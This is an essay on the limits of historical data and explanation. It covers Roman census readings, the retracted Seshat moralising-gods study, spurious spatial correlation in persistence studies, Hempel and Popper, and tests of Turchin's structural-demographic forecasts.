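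Copying errors explain some oddities in the series. Two figures survive for the census of 265/4 BC, 382,234 and 292,334. Rome also gave citizenship to its Italian allies after their revolt, and to the people living north of the Po in 49 BC. But Scheidel (2007), in *Roman population size*, shows that new citizens can't account for the whole rise. If the allies and northerners outnumbered the 400,000 or so citizens of 115/4 BC by four to one, the total would be about two million, only half the return for 28 BC.

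Either the earlier censuses missed a great many citizens or the officials of 28 BC were counting different people. Karl Julius Beloch in the nineteenth century and Peter Brunt in the twentieth argued that the Republic reported only men aged 17 and over, and that Augustus added women and children. Historians call this the low count. Supporters of the high count, including Tenney Frank and Elio Lo Cascio, think the returns covered only adult men throughout. With ancient death rates, adult men would make up a little under a third of the population, so the high count requires multiplying the return by more than three.

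| | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| The 4,063,000 citizens of 28 BC | Men, women and children | Men aged 17 and over |
| Adult male citizens in 28 BC | About 1.25 million | About 4.06 million |
| Change since the 910,000 of 70/69 BC | Up by more than a third | Four and a half times as many |
| Everyone in Italy under Augustus, including slaves | 5.5–6.5 million | 15–16 million |

The two readings imply different trends as well as different totals. On the low count, there were about 340,000 more adult male citizens in 28 BC than in 70/69 BC, and the northerners who became citizens in 49 BC could account for most of them. The free population of Italy would then have grown very little by natural increase, and may have shrunk. On the high count, there were over three million more men on the rolls, far too many to have come from the north. In that case, the Republic's censuses must have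 missed a huge number of people, and the free population must also have been growing strongly.

When Tiberius Gracchus proposed to redistribute public land in 133 BC, Italy may have been running short of free farmers as war took the men and slaves took over their work, or it may have had too many heirs for the land available. Either would have made land a political issue, but they are opposite structural causes. A historian testing whether population pressure helped to destroy the Republic could reach either answer from the same census return, depending on whether they assume that Augustus's officials counted wives and children.

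No surviving ancient text mentions a change in who was counted, so the high count is the simpler reading. The case against it comes from evidence outside the census. Romans bought slaves on a huge scale during these centuries, which is hard to explain if free labourers were plentiful and cheap. Italians also made up 62% of the legionaries of known origin between 30 BC and AD 41, but only 22% between AD 69 and 117. If Italy had been crowded, its young men would probably not have turned down steady army pay. Scheidel reckons that the high count also implies a later peak of perhaps 18 to 20 million people in Italy, a level the country didn't reach again until the nineteenth century.

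The low count has a problem too. It implies that northern Italy had only about 1.5 to 2.5 million people in Roman times, compared with estimates of 6 or 7 million for 1300. The medieval figures are also partly guesswork, but it would be surprising if they were wrong by a factor of three. Scheidel acknowledges that he previously argued for the low count. He concludes that the high count is the least persuasive option and wishes historians would take the middle ground more seriously.

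*Counting Romans* (Hin 2009) offers one version of the middle count. It suggests that the Republic reported only legally independent adult men, leaving out those still under a living father's authority, and that Augustus then reported all legally independent citizens, of either sex and any age. Scheidel's rough calculation for this reading gives about 10 million citizens in 28 BC. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), describes the middle count as only modestly above the low one and thinks the debate has largely settled on 4 to 5 million free people in Italy. That is probably about right, but historians got there by asking which population was believable for Italy, and more censuses of the same kind would not have helped them.

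### Gods before writing

In the Roman dispute, everyone can see that data are missing. A gap in one column of a large database is easier to overlook, especially if somebody has filled it with a zero.

According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers trust one another, and so helped large societies form. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested the idea in a Letter to *Nature*, using Seshat, a databank in which researchers record the features of past societies century by century. They reported the opposite order, with moralising gods appearing only after societies had grown to around a million people.

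In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues examined the data and code. Of the 801 observations about moralising gods, 490, or 61%, were labelled "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code changed all of these to "absent", a change not mentioned in the Letter. In the 12 regions that mattered most for the timing, Seshat contained only one known absence, in China's Middle Yellow River valley, from before the gods' first recorded appearance, and other historians dispute it.

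Most of the unknowns came from small societies without writing, and specialists in religion could see that this would make beliefs seem to begin later than they did. As Beheim and colleagues explain in their supplement, a belief enters the databank only if people hold it, someone writes it down in enough detail, the text survives, and modern scholars find and understand it. Each step can delay the first recorded date, but none can make it earlier than the belief itself. The databank first records moralising gods in Hawaii when the Europeans who described them arrived. Accounts of other Polynesian religions suggest that Hawaiians feared supernatural punishment long before then.

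Social complexity is easier to detect without texts than belief in gods is, since archaeologists can find large buildings and coins. The comparison therefore used fairly early dates for complexity and late dates for the gods. Some regions also changed implausibly fast in the data, because the researchers had given conquered places the characteristics of their conquerors. The recorded populations of the Deccan in India, Sogdiana in Central Asia and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan rose from a few thousand to about 20 million within a century, just before the gods first appeared in the data.

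When the critics moved the first appearance of moralising gods in each region back by a hundred years, the smallest step the data allowed, the result reversed, and the steep rise in complexity came after the gods. The gods also came first when the critics dropped the unknown values. Using a model, they estimated that moralising gods probably emerged about 950 years before the first record of them, give or take several centuries.

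The first of these checks is more convincing, because a finding about thousands of years of history shouldn't depend on dating beliefs to the right century. Dropping the unknowns is less convincing because nearly all the known values are "present". A model fitted to data with hardly any societies that lacked moralising gods will predict such gods everywhere, even in the smallest and simplest societies. So the reversal shows that the original finding was an artefact of the coding, but it is weak evidence that the gods came first. The critics also had a stake in the result. Six of them worked on a rival database, and another, Ara Norenzayan, had written the book that made the Big Gods hypothesis famous.

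Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the Letter in 2021, though three of them disagreed. All three then joined Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) in defending the original conclusion in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. They report that correcting the handling of missing data does not significantly change the main findings. They also expanded the database and used a more direct test of causation. The largest increases in complexity still came before belief in the gods appeared, and this belief did not seem to contribute to later growth.

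They may be right, since a retraction removes evidence without showing that the conclusion was false, and a larger database with better coding deserves more weight than the first attempt. But better statistics cannot recover a belief that nobody wrote down. The most useful new evidence would come from well-documented small societies where a careful observer looked for moralising gods and found none, because those absences would be real.

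### When neighbours are not separate cases

A database with no guesses, gaps or doubtful categories can still mislead if its rows are not independent cases. This is the main worry about persistence studies, in which economists try to show that something in the distant past affected the same places long afterwards. Well-known examples link medieval massacres of Jews to votes for the Nazis, and the slave trade to poverty and mistrust in modern Africa.

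Persistence studies often report very strong results. Researchers usually measure this strength with the *t*-statistic, which is the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. They normally count anything above about 2 as significant, because chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Persistence studies often report 4 or 5. A researcher might get a 2 by trying enough combinations of variables, but it is hard to imagine anyone getting a 5 that way.

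Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how it can happen without any such fiddling. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". The two variables came from unrelated random patterns that varied smoothly across the map. In repeated runs, 38% of the *t*-statistics were above 2 and 8% were above 4. Because neighbouring towns had similar values, the data contained far less information than 250 independent observations would, and the standard errors were much too small. Kelly (2019) had earlier compared the patterns people find in this kind of noise to faces in clouds.

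They built a placebo test around this idea. For a given study, they remove the broad geographical trend from the historical variable and measure how quickly the similarity between two places fades with distance. They then generate many fake variables that are equally smooth but random, and substitute each one for the real variable in the study's regression. If history mattered, the real variable should do better than nearly all the fakes.

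The fakes also test the study's standard errors. If the errors are right, about 5% of the fakes should look significant at the 5% level. Conley and Kelly examined one leading regression from each of 30 published studies, and could run the test on 24 of them as originally specified. In 21 of the 24, at least 10% of the fakes looked significant. In one, about Jesuit missions in South America, more than half did.

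Even so, 17 of the 24 real variables beat the fakes at the usual 5% standard. That fell to 10 when Conley and Kelly added simple controls for location, such as latitude and longitude. They then used a more flexible surface to capture broad geographic patterns, and treated the places as a few large blocks, usually four, instead of as dozens or thousands of independent cases. Only two variables still passed. One study linked the activity of the Spanish Inquisition to modern incomes, and the other linked folk tales in which tricksters get punished to trust. Across all 30 studies, this procedure left two effects significant at 5% and two more at 10%.

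One result that weakened came from a regression in which Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson related modern property rights to the death rates of European settlers in 64 former colonies. Adding three terms for location cut the estimated effect by more than half and reduced the *t*-statistic from 4 to about 1.5. This is one regression from a long paper, and Conley and Kelly insist that they were not trying to disprove any particular study.

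Although only two of the thirty results remained significant, the other twenty-eight are not necessarily false. With only four blocks, an effect needs a *t*-statistic of about 3.2 to count as significant, so real but modest effects will often fall short. The flexible surface may also absorb some real historical effects, because empires, religions and diseases also spread across maps in smooth patterns. Conley and Kelly say that the effects may be large or trivial, and that the available data can't show which. Perhaps more worryingly, in 18 of the 27 studies whose maps they could divide into three regions, at least one region had an effect in the opposite direction from the whole. In one study, all three did. These regressions left out most of the original controls, but a strong and general legacy of the past should be more consistent across regions.

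The knowledge that exposed this fault came more from statistics than from history. William Gosset, who published as "Student", was already writing about false correlations due to position in time or space in 1914. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, find that when the dependence between places is strong enough, false results still look significant after the usual corrections. Practice is changing. Becker, Boll and Voth (2025), in *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*, provide software to detect and correct the problem, and two of them had co-written studies that Conley and Kelly tested.

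Some newer work holds up, at least in part, when tested against random data. *Environmental Threat and the Nation* (2026) relates earthquake risk to national attachment in 494 regions, and compares the real map of risk with 1,000 random ones. Between 9% and 17% of the random maps looked significant at the 5% level, so the study's usual standard errors were too small. The result for the main index of attachment still held up, with a 2 or 3% probability that chance would produce one as strong. The results for the index's separate components were weaker.

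### What survives

Some differences are so large that errors in the data don't matter. The modern rise in incomes is one example, and Rome's mobilisation against Hannibal is another. In 212 BC, Rome had about 12% of all its citizens under arms on the low population count, or a little over 6% on the high count. Prussia reached 6 or 7% in 1760 and 1813, and Sweden nearly 8% in 1709. So even on the high count, Rome was in the same range as some of the most heavily militarised European states of later centuries. But the Roman census returns can't show whether the free population was rising or falling a century and a half later, because the disagreement over how to read them is as large as the change in question.

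The other protection is a second kind of evidence whose errors have different causes, but such evidence is hard to find. Archaeologists have surveyed fields around Rome for traces of ancient farms, and Rob Witcher used the results to estimate that about 710,000 people lived within 100 kilometres of the city, excluding the city itself. This estimate fits the low count. But small farms leave few traces, and Scheidel calculates that if the surveys missed 80 to 85% of them, the same finds would fit the high count. Anyone who chooses a detection rate because it gives a believable population has not tested the population figure.

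Lead in the Greenland ice is a better check on the Roman economy. Roman smelters got much of their silver from lead ores, and their furnaces sent lead into the air. Winds carried a little of it to Greenland, where it fell with the snow and was buried in datable layers. Early studies had only a few samples, but in 2018 Joseph McConnell and colleagues published a continuous record from 1100 BC to AD 800, with more than one measurement per year. Emissions peaked in the first two centuries of the Empire, dropped at the time of the Antonine plague, which began in the 160s, and stayed low for over five hundred years.

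The lead record reflects mining and smelting, a small part of any economy. Much of the lead came from Spain, so flooded or exhausted Spanish mines could lower the curve while farmers elsewhere did well. The curve could also fall if the state minted coins from old silver or switched to gold. Changes in the wind also affect the record, although McConnell's team used an atmospheric model to account for how the lead travelled.

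Shipwrecks give a rough idea of how much trade there was. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue lists about 1,200 ancient and medieval wrecks, mostly in the Mediterranean, and they cluster in the last two centuries BC and the first two AD. Divers usually spot an ancient wreck by its cargo of amphorae, the clay jars in which merchants shipped wine and oil. When merchants changed to wooden barrels, which rot, their wrecks became much harder to find. Divers have also searched the coasts of France and Italy far more thoroughly than those of North Africa. Many wrecks can be dated only to within a century or two. Plotting each wreck at the middle of its range puts the peak in the first century BC, while spreading it evenly across the range can move the peak into the first century AD.

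Still, different things distort the two records. A change from jars to barrels makes shipwrecks harder to find, while an exhausted mine in Spain reduces the lead in Greenland's ice. Both records are high around the time of Augustus and far lower by AD 600, and it would take two unrelated errors to produce that pattern by accident. The records are not perfectly independent, because both give too much weight to the western Mediterranean, and they don't establish when the Roman economy peaked. But they make it very likely that the economy grew and then shrank a great deal, at least in the west.

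Lead and shipwreck data don't show that Romans became richer. If trade and population both double, the average person is no better off. To estimate living standards from these data, a historian has to divide by the population, which means deciding whom Augustus's census counted.

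## Whether history has laws: cycles of political violence

A historian with perfect figures for Rome's population, wages and debts over time could not explain the fall of the Republic without some reason to think that one of these affected another. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that the reason must always be a general law.

### Hempel and the missing laws

Hempel set out this view in his 1942 essay "The Function of General Laws in History". He argued that to explain an event is to show why anyone who knew the facts should have expected it. The event must follow logically from statements about conditions at a particular time and place, combined with general laws that connect such conditions with such events. For example, a car radiator cracks overnight because it was full of water, the temperature fell far below freezing, and water expands when it freezes.

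Hempel saw no reason why history should be different. One of his examples was the farmers who left the Dust Bowl for California in the 1930s because drought had ruined their living and California seemed to offer a better one. He thought this explains their move only if people generally migrate to places with better living conditions. Similarly, anyone who traces a revolution to growing discontent relies on some regularity linking the two. According to Understanding Society's *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), Hempel accepted that historians almost never state such laws. He called what they usually offer an "explanation sketch", with gaps where the laws should go.

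The gaps have proved very hard to fill. Most people in the Dust Bowl stayed where they were, so the law about migration is false as it stands. Anyone who tries to repair it will probably keep adding conditions until it describes only the people who left. The philosopher Alan Donagan objected in the 1960s that history has virtually no good examples of universal laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, other critics argued that historians don't need them. Michael Scriven held that an argument can explain an event without proving that it had to happen. William Dray held that we often explain an action by working out the person's reasons for it.

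Many social scientists now look for mechanisms instead of laws. In *Dynamics of Contention* (2001), Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly rejected laws of revolution and searched for processes that recur in different conflicts. They found competition and radicalisation in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement, but these combined with other processes in different ways and produced different results.

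This reply succeeds against universal laws, but it is more compatible with Hempel's view than it seems. A historian who explains Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon by his fear of prosecution is relying on a generalisation, and so is anyone who says that competition between factions radicalised the Jacobins. Such generalisations are loose and have many exceptions, but a forecaster might still be able to use them to judge when a revolution has become more likely.

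### Popper's case against prediction

Karl Popper attacked a bolder idea, which he called historicism. Historicists believe that history follows laws or rhythms, and that by discovering them we can learn where it is going. Popper's main target was Marx, who expected capitalism to break down into socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps of Popper's best-known argument:

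1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot scientifically predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper supported the second premise by pointing out that nobody can know in advance what people will later discover. Thomas Malthus, for example, predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, but he could not have known what later generations would learn about farming and birth control.

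The first two steps are not enough to establish the third, because something unpredictable can strongly influence a process and still leave parts of it predictable. Insurers cannot predict which houses will burn down, but they can predict roughly how many will, because many separate accidents average out. Popper partly accepted this. Immediately after giving the argument, he said that it did not rule out every social prediction, and that economists could still predict what would happen under specified conditions. The argument is also weaker for societies in which useful knowledge grew slowly, as it did for most of history before 1800.

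Popper's second argument is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, so they know the conditions will hold. Societies trade, invade one another and keep changing, so success in forecasting eclipses gives no reason to expect success in forecasting revolutions. Popper added that historicists confuse laws with trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, as the failure of von Foerster's population curve showed.

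*Revisiting Popper* (Understanding Society, 2009) concludes that sociology and economics cannot provide general theories that predict large historical changes. Structural-demographic theory is the most developed attempt at such a theory.

### From population growth to breakdown

Jack Goldstone began work on the theory as a graduate student at Harvard in the late 1970s. In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls being puzzled that revolutions cluster in time. Revolts broke out across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-seventeenth century, and another wave began in the late eighteenth. In each wave, rulers fought elites, elites fought one another, and peasants and workers rose up too. He wanted to find a cause that could strain all these relationships at once, in several countries. When a class he was supposed to help teach fell through, he took a job on a demography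 course instead. There he learned how the American baby boom had affected everything from housing to government deficits, and wondered what a longer population surge would do to a poorer, more rigid society.

His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Population grows faster than the supply of food and land.
2. Rents rise and wages fall. People without land move to the cities, where large numbers of young people are easier to organise.
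3. Some families profit from higher rents and growing towns, and seek elite positions. The number of positions doesn't keep up, so elite families compete more fiercely.
4. Larger armies and higher prices raise the state's costs. Elites and commoners both resist new taxes, and the state runs into debt.
5. The state now faces an angry population and a divided elite when it can least afford to, and its authority may collapse.

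Goldstone found that population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion he examined between 1500 and 1900. It had barely grown in the quieter periods, roughly 1450–1550 and 1660–1760. His dissertation committee rejected the proposal. Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, told him that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure, and that the data were probably too poor.

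The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on fewer cases than it seems to. If the revolts came in waves across connected countries, Goldstone was effectively comparing two or three turbulent periods with two quiet ones. The quiet periods weren't entirely quiet either, since the Wars of the Roses in England and the German Peasants' War both fell between 1450 and 1550.

Peter Turchin, who trained as a zoologist, and the historian Sergey Nefedov turned Goldstone's account of breakdown into a repeating cycle. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes it in his Slate Star Codex review of their book *Secular Cycles* (2009). After a disaster, land is plentiful and the population grows for about a century. About fifty years of "stagflation" follow, when wages are low, elites are very rich, and cities and universities absorb people who have nowhere else to go. Then comes a crisis of famine,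 disease and civil war. A depression of up to 150 years may follow, because nobles survive famine and plague better than peasants do and keep fighting over a smaller surplus until their numbers fall. The cycle takes two or three centuries.

Alexander found the third step puzzling. If one baron rules a thousand peasants, twice as many peasants should need twice as many barons. He suggests several possible explanations. There is only ever one king, nobles may have more surviving children than peasants, and each generation of nobles may expect to live better than the last. These mechanisms are all plausible, but a historian would need different evidence for each.

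The depression phase also makes the theory harder to refute. Turchin and Nefedov count the Wars of the Roses as one of their crises, though the Black Death had left England with far fewer people than in 1300. A civil war can therefore fit the theory whether population is high or low, provided that there are too many nobles, so testing the theory depends almost entirely on whether historians can count the nobles.

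### Measuring the pressure

Supporters of the theory compare revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly, and then some event releases it. Turchin (2011), in *Social Tipping Points and Trend Reversals*, gives the example of the Tunisian fruit vendor who triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. No one could have predicted his act, but Turchin thinks researchers can measure and forecast the pressures that allowed it to start an uprising. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, add that such pressures also cause many of the triggers.

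To measure it, Goldstone proposed a political stress index, written Ψ (the Greek letter psi):

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is mass mobilisation potential, EMP is elite mobilisation potential, and SFD is state fiscal distress. In Turchin's version for the United States, each is also a product.

| Factor | Formula | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| MMP | (1/*w*) × (*U*/*N*) × *A* | *w*: workers' wages divided by GDP per person; *U*/*N*: share of the population living in cities; *A*: share aged 20 to 29 |
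| EMP | (1/*ε*) × *E*/(*sN*) | *ε*: average elite income divided by GDP per person; *E*: number of elites; *sN*: number of government posts, a share *s* of the population *N* |
| SFD | (*Y*/*G*) × (1 − *T*) | *Y*/*G*: national debt divided by GDP; *T*: share of people who trust the government |

The wage term is relative. If wages rise by 1% while GDP per person rises by 2%, *w* falls and the index goes up, even though workers can buy more than before.

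Multiplying the three factors magnifies simultaneous increases. If each rises by 20%, the index rises by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728), whereas an average of the three would rise by only 20%. Multiplying the factors also implies a claim about causes. If one factor is close to zero, the index stays close to zero however high the other two are, so a solvent and trusted state should be able to withstand both poverty and quarrelling elites. The claim is reasonable, but Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, point out that other formulas are possible and that there is no fundamental theory of unrest on which to base the choice.

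Errors in the factors also multiply, so if each one could be 30% too high or too low, the index could be anywhere from about a third of its true value to more than double it.

The most doubtful factor is the one that the theory treats as most important. Turchin did not count the American elite for the forecasting model. He calculated its size from wages, on the assumption that when workers get a smaller share of output, more people can become rich. If *e* is the elite's share of the population (*E*/*N*), it changes each year by

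de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

Here *w*₀ is the relative wage at which nobody moves up or down on balance, and μ₀ sets the speed. He also calculated elite incomes, by sharing out whatever part of GDP the workers do not receive:

ε = (1 − λw)/e

where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting this into the formula for EMP brings in *e* a second time, so doubling the elite's share quadruples EMP. In effect, much of the "elite overproduction" in the model is a record of past wages.

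### Rome's three waves

Turchin and Nefedov also find a shorter cycle, in which violence peaks every 40 to 60 years. In Turchin's explanation, radicalism spreads through a population like an infection until enough people tire of the violence and suppress the radicals. Their children, who have not lived through the violence, are open to radicalism again. These peaks are small when the long cycle is in a good phase, but become civil wars when it is in a bad one.

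The late Roman Republic seems to fit the cyclical pattern well. The killing of Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC was a limited outbreak, because Rome had not yet entered its crisis. The war with the Italian allies and Sulla's civil wars followed in 91–82 BC, and the wars of Caesar and Octavian in 49–27 BC. Each wave was larger than the last, and the starting dates are 42 years apart.

The dates look less regular once the outbreaks between them are included. In 121 BC a consul's men killed Tiberius's brother Gaius and, by Plutarch's figure, about 3,000 of his followers, roughly ten times as many people as died in 133 BC. A mob killed the tribune Saturninus in 100 BC. Lepidus marched on Rome in 77 BC, and Catiline raised an army in 63 BC. Turchin and Nefedov could fairly group the two Gracchi into one wave and treat the other outbreaks as minor, but the rhythm would then depend partly on how they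 sort the events. Three waves also leave only two intervals, which are too few to distinguish a cycle from coincidence.

In the Slate Star Codex review, Alexander checked whether the authors had read their cycles into the data. He thought they had not picked countries for convenience, since England, France, Rome and Russia are obvious choices for two Russian authors who needed good records. When he tried Chinese dynasties himself, he got cycles of 240, 241 and 324 years. But he had to split the Han dynasty into two cycles and keep the Jin in one, and he admitted that a hostile reader could call this convenient.

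Next Alexander looked at how the choice of statistics differs from case to case. Some variation is unavoidable, because wage records survive from one place and pottery from another, but it lets the authors omit whatever doesn't fit. He was impressed by a chart of lead in Greenland's ice, which seemed to show a peak for each of four Roman cycles, under the kings, the Republic, the early Empire and the late Empire. He then found several other Roman indicators online, but none had the four peaks. McConnell's lead record also stays low after the Antonine plague, so any peak under the late Empire must have been small.

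Alexander's other worry was about composite scores such as an "instability index", which a researcher can adjust until the expected pattern appears. Turchin took his index from a work published in 1937, so he at least didn't design it to fit the theory. Alexander concluded that the authors were probably "on the level", but that he didn't know enough history to detect subtler overfitting, which seems fair. His search for other indicators went against the theory. It is the most informative of these checks because it was the only one that could easily have done so.

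Bret Devereaux's more basic objection, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), is that nobody knows how many elite Romans there were. The only figure for the Republic's top census class is for 225 BC. Polybius reported it some eighty years later, and he may have miscalculated or counted a different group. Historians know the minimum fortune a senator needed under the emperors, but not what the average senator owned or how many equally rich families stayed out of politics. Even the figure for the state budget under Augustus, around 800 million sesterces, is a rough guess. Devereaux says that such data could not reveal a modest but important rise in the number of elites. Anyone who claims to see one has probably assumed that complex societies overproduce elites and then interpreted the evidence to fit.

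The Roman case can test the explanation behind the stress index, but not the index itself. Estimates of Italy's population vary threefold, so even if historians knew the exact number of elites, their share of the population would be just as uncertain. Because that share enters the American model's elite factor twice, the elite factor would be uncertain ninefold. The index's last component, distrust of government, comes from opinion polls, which Rome did not have.

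Turchin and Nefedov have one measure that does not require counting the elite. The names of most consuls survive, and often their fathers' names, so historians can work out how open the top office was. Under the early Empire, the share of consuls whose fathers had also been consuls fell from 46% to 18% during the first century, then rose to 32% by the end of the second. That fits a phase of easy promotion followed by a tighter one. But by then the emperor decided who became consul, and emperors created extra consulships each year, which would lower the share even if the number of candidates stayed the same. The figures also leave out the men who failed to gain high office, and the theory is mainly about them.

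### The forecast of 2010

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected of the coming decade. Turchin replied that it would probably be "a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe". In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that his model's results for the United States had frightened him, and that he was a little surprised when the journal printed them. His *Nature* piece had no room to explain the method, which he published in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013).

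Turchin's forecast went against the recent trend. Riots in the large Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and in 2011 Steven Pinker published a book arguing that violence had fallen and explaining why. Turchin also left the 50-year cycle out of his forecast. The cycle had peaked in America around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which implied another peak around 2020, and he thought this would only make matters worse.

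In 2020, Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database that counts political events each year from news reports. The database defines an anti-government demonstration as a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people, and a riot as a violent one of more than 100. Demonstrations and riots rose about tenfold after 2010 in both the United States and Britain, and also increased in France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, so they did not include the protests and riots that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Turchin and Korotayev discuss these in a postscript as an example of a trigger acting on pressures that had been building for years.

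Turchin deserves credit for getting the direction right when many people expected the opposite, but it is less clear how much the result supports the theory.

When American unrest peaked in the late 1960s, riots outnumbered demonstrations, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were about five times as frequent as riots. The theory is supposed to explain revolutions, civil wars and state breakdown, whereas many peaceful marches may be a sign that a political system is coping. Turchin and Korotayev sensibly used demonstrations and riots because revolutions and purges are too rare in rich democracies to analyse, but this means they tested a milder claim than the one the theory is known for.

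The counts could also be wrong. Turchin and Korotayev compared the database with an independent one and found similar broad trends, but their comparison stops at 2010, before the decade in question. The sharp rise in all five countries might have a shared cause, such as the financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, or it might reflect a change in how the compilers found events, which would raise every country's count at once. There is no direct evidence of such a change, but Stachowiak and Pasek report that the same database differs grossly from official Polish figures on strikes.

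British unrest adds less support than it seems to. Turchin and Korotayev conclude that structural-demographic models accurately predicted events in both countries. But Ortmans and colleagues published the British model, in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*, in 2017, when most of the decade was over.

A fair test would need three things that the 2010 forecast lacked, starting with a threshold. Turchin predicted "growing instability" without specifying how much, so a 10% rise would arguably have counted as a success. He could have predicted, for example, that riots would return to the level of the late 1960s.

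The forecast should also be compared with simpler ones. By 2010 the counts of violent events were so low that they could hardly fall further, and someone with no theory might have guessed that they would rise back towards their long-run average. American unemployment was close to 10%, which might also have suggested that violence would increase. A structural model deserves credit only for what it adds to simple guesses like these, but the retrospective compares it mainly with the view that violence would keep declining.

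The test would also need countries where the model predicted calm. Researchers could calculate the index for twenty countries in advance, rank them, and see whether the highest-ranked countries had more unrest than the lowest-ranked. A worldwide change in news coverage or technology would affect both groups, so it could not produce the difference by itself. Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and Britain, and both predicted rising unrest.

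### Poland, Japan and the crises that did not happen

The Polish study is a step towards such a test. Stachowiak and Pasek calculated the index twice, once with Turchin's equations for the elite and once with official figures on managers, doctors, lawyers and similar groups. Neither version showed appreciable stress in recent years. That would be a useful prediction of calm, but Stachowiak and Pasek also say that Poland already shows signs of unrest and democratic decline.

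Turchin's elite equation performed badly for Poland. When the elite was set at 10% of the population in 1990, the equation gave 2% for 2020. When the elite was set at 10% in 2020, the equation gave about 22% for 1998. Starting from the observed figure for 1998 produced a negative number of elites by 2020, and a longer run from 1950 put 93% of Poles in the elite in the 1990s.

The equation shows why. With μ₀ = 0.1 and *w*₀ = 1, the values taken from Turchin's American model, a relative wage of 0.8 adds 2.5 percentage points to the elite every year. An elite that starts at 10% would pass 100% after 36 years, since nothing in the equation slows its growth. Elsewhere in his 2013 paper, Turchin also set μ₀ to 0.002, fifty times smaller, with little explanation.

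Even so, the simulated index closely matched the timing of the fall of communism in 1989, so the authors think the model deserves more work. The match could equally be a reason for caution, because a model that dates one revolution correctly while placing nearly everyone in the elite may have dated others correctly for the wrong reasons.

Poland also had a surge of people in their twenties around 2006, and no upheaval followed. One suggested explanation is that many of them emigrated after the country joined the European Union in 2004. The share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20% to more than 40%. Popper had this kind of open border in mind when he denied that societies are isolated systems. Turchin and Nefedov accept that their cycles apply only to the extent that a society is self-contained, which Rome roughly was at its height and Poland has seldom been.

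More forecasts are now on record. *Structural-Demographic Theory*, a page on Peter Turchin's website, lists a September 2025 analysis of Japan by Georg Orlandi and Turchin that runs to 2050, so later researchers can check it. For America, Turchin said in a November 2025 interview that the country was in the middle of a revolution and should not expect calm soon. He and Korotayev had earlier put the median length of such turbulent periods at 10 to 15 years. If this one began soon after 2010, it has lasted about that long, but the starting date is not agreed, so nobody can say when it would be overdue to end.

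Commentators often apply the theory only after something has happened. *Work on Political Instability*, another page on the site, lists an October 2026 editorial in *Le Point* that credited Turchin with understanding the causes of recent violence in Paris. Ten days later *Le Monde* reported sociologists' objections to the idea of elite overproduction, which, according to the headline, misses what young people are angry about. In the same article, Turchin opposed restricting access to universities, which some readers might see as the obvious remedy.

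High pressure does not always lead to breakdown. The retrospective lists about twenty crises that researchers have studied with the theory, and nearly all of them are famous upheavals. Such a list can't show how often similar pressures did not lead to upheaval. Turchin and Korotayev also admit that the earliest tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same cases to build the theory. In *Crises Averted* (2025), Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, including Turchin, have begun to study societies that came under the same pressures but avoided crisis through reform.

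In Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, the Chartists gathered millions of signatures on petitions for the vote, and there were riots and an armed rising in Wales. Parliament refused the petitions but repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive, and no revolution followed. In France, a revolution overthrew the king in 1848. Equally high readings on the political stress index would have correctly predicted trouble in both countries. To explain why only France had a revolution, a historian has to look at what each government conceded and when.

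## What close study of an episode can establish

Suppose a historian thinks Britain escaped revolution in 1848 because Parliament had repealed the grain tariffs. We can test this by checking the smaller claims it implies about dates, motives and behaviour, any of which could be false, and we don't need a general law of revolutions to do so.

The dates partly fit the idea that repealing the Corn Laws prevented unrest in Britain. Parliament voted for repeal in 1846, and a mass meeting of Chartists in London ended peacefully in April 1848. But the tariff fell in stages until 1849, and a bad harvest made wheat more expensive in 1847 than it had been before the vote. Cheap bread therefore probably did not keep the country quiet. A more likely explanation is that repeal satisfied the middle-class reformers who had campaigned for it.

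If repeal had won these reformers over, we would expect them to have helped the government when the Chartists gathered. Tens of thousands of men did enrol as special constables that April, many of them from the middle class. In France, the government had refused even a modest extension of the vote, and when crowds filled the streets of Paris in February, much of the National Guard, a largely middle-class militia, would not defend the king. The contrast is suggestive, but a London shopkeeper might have enrolled only to protect his shop. Letters and diaries could help to establish why such men enrolled, but the political stress index could not.

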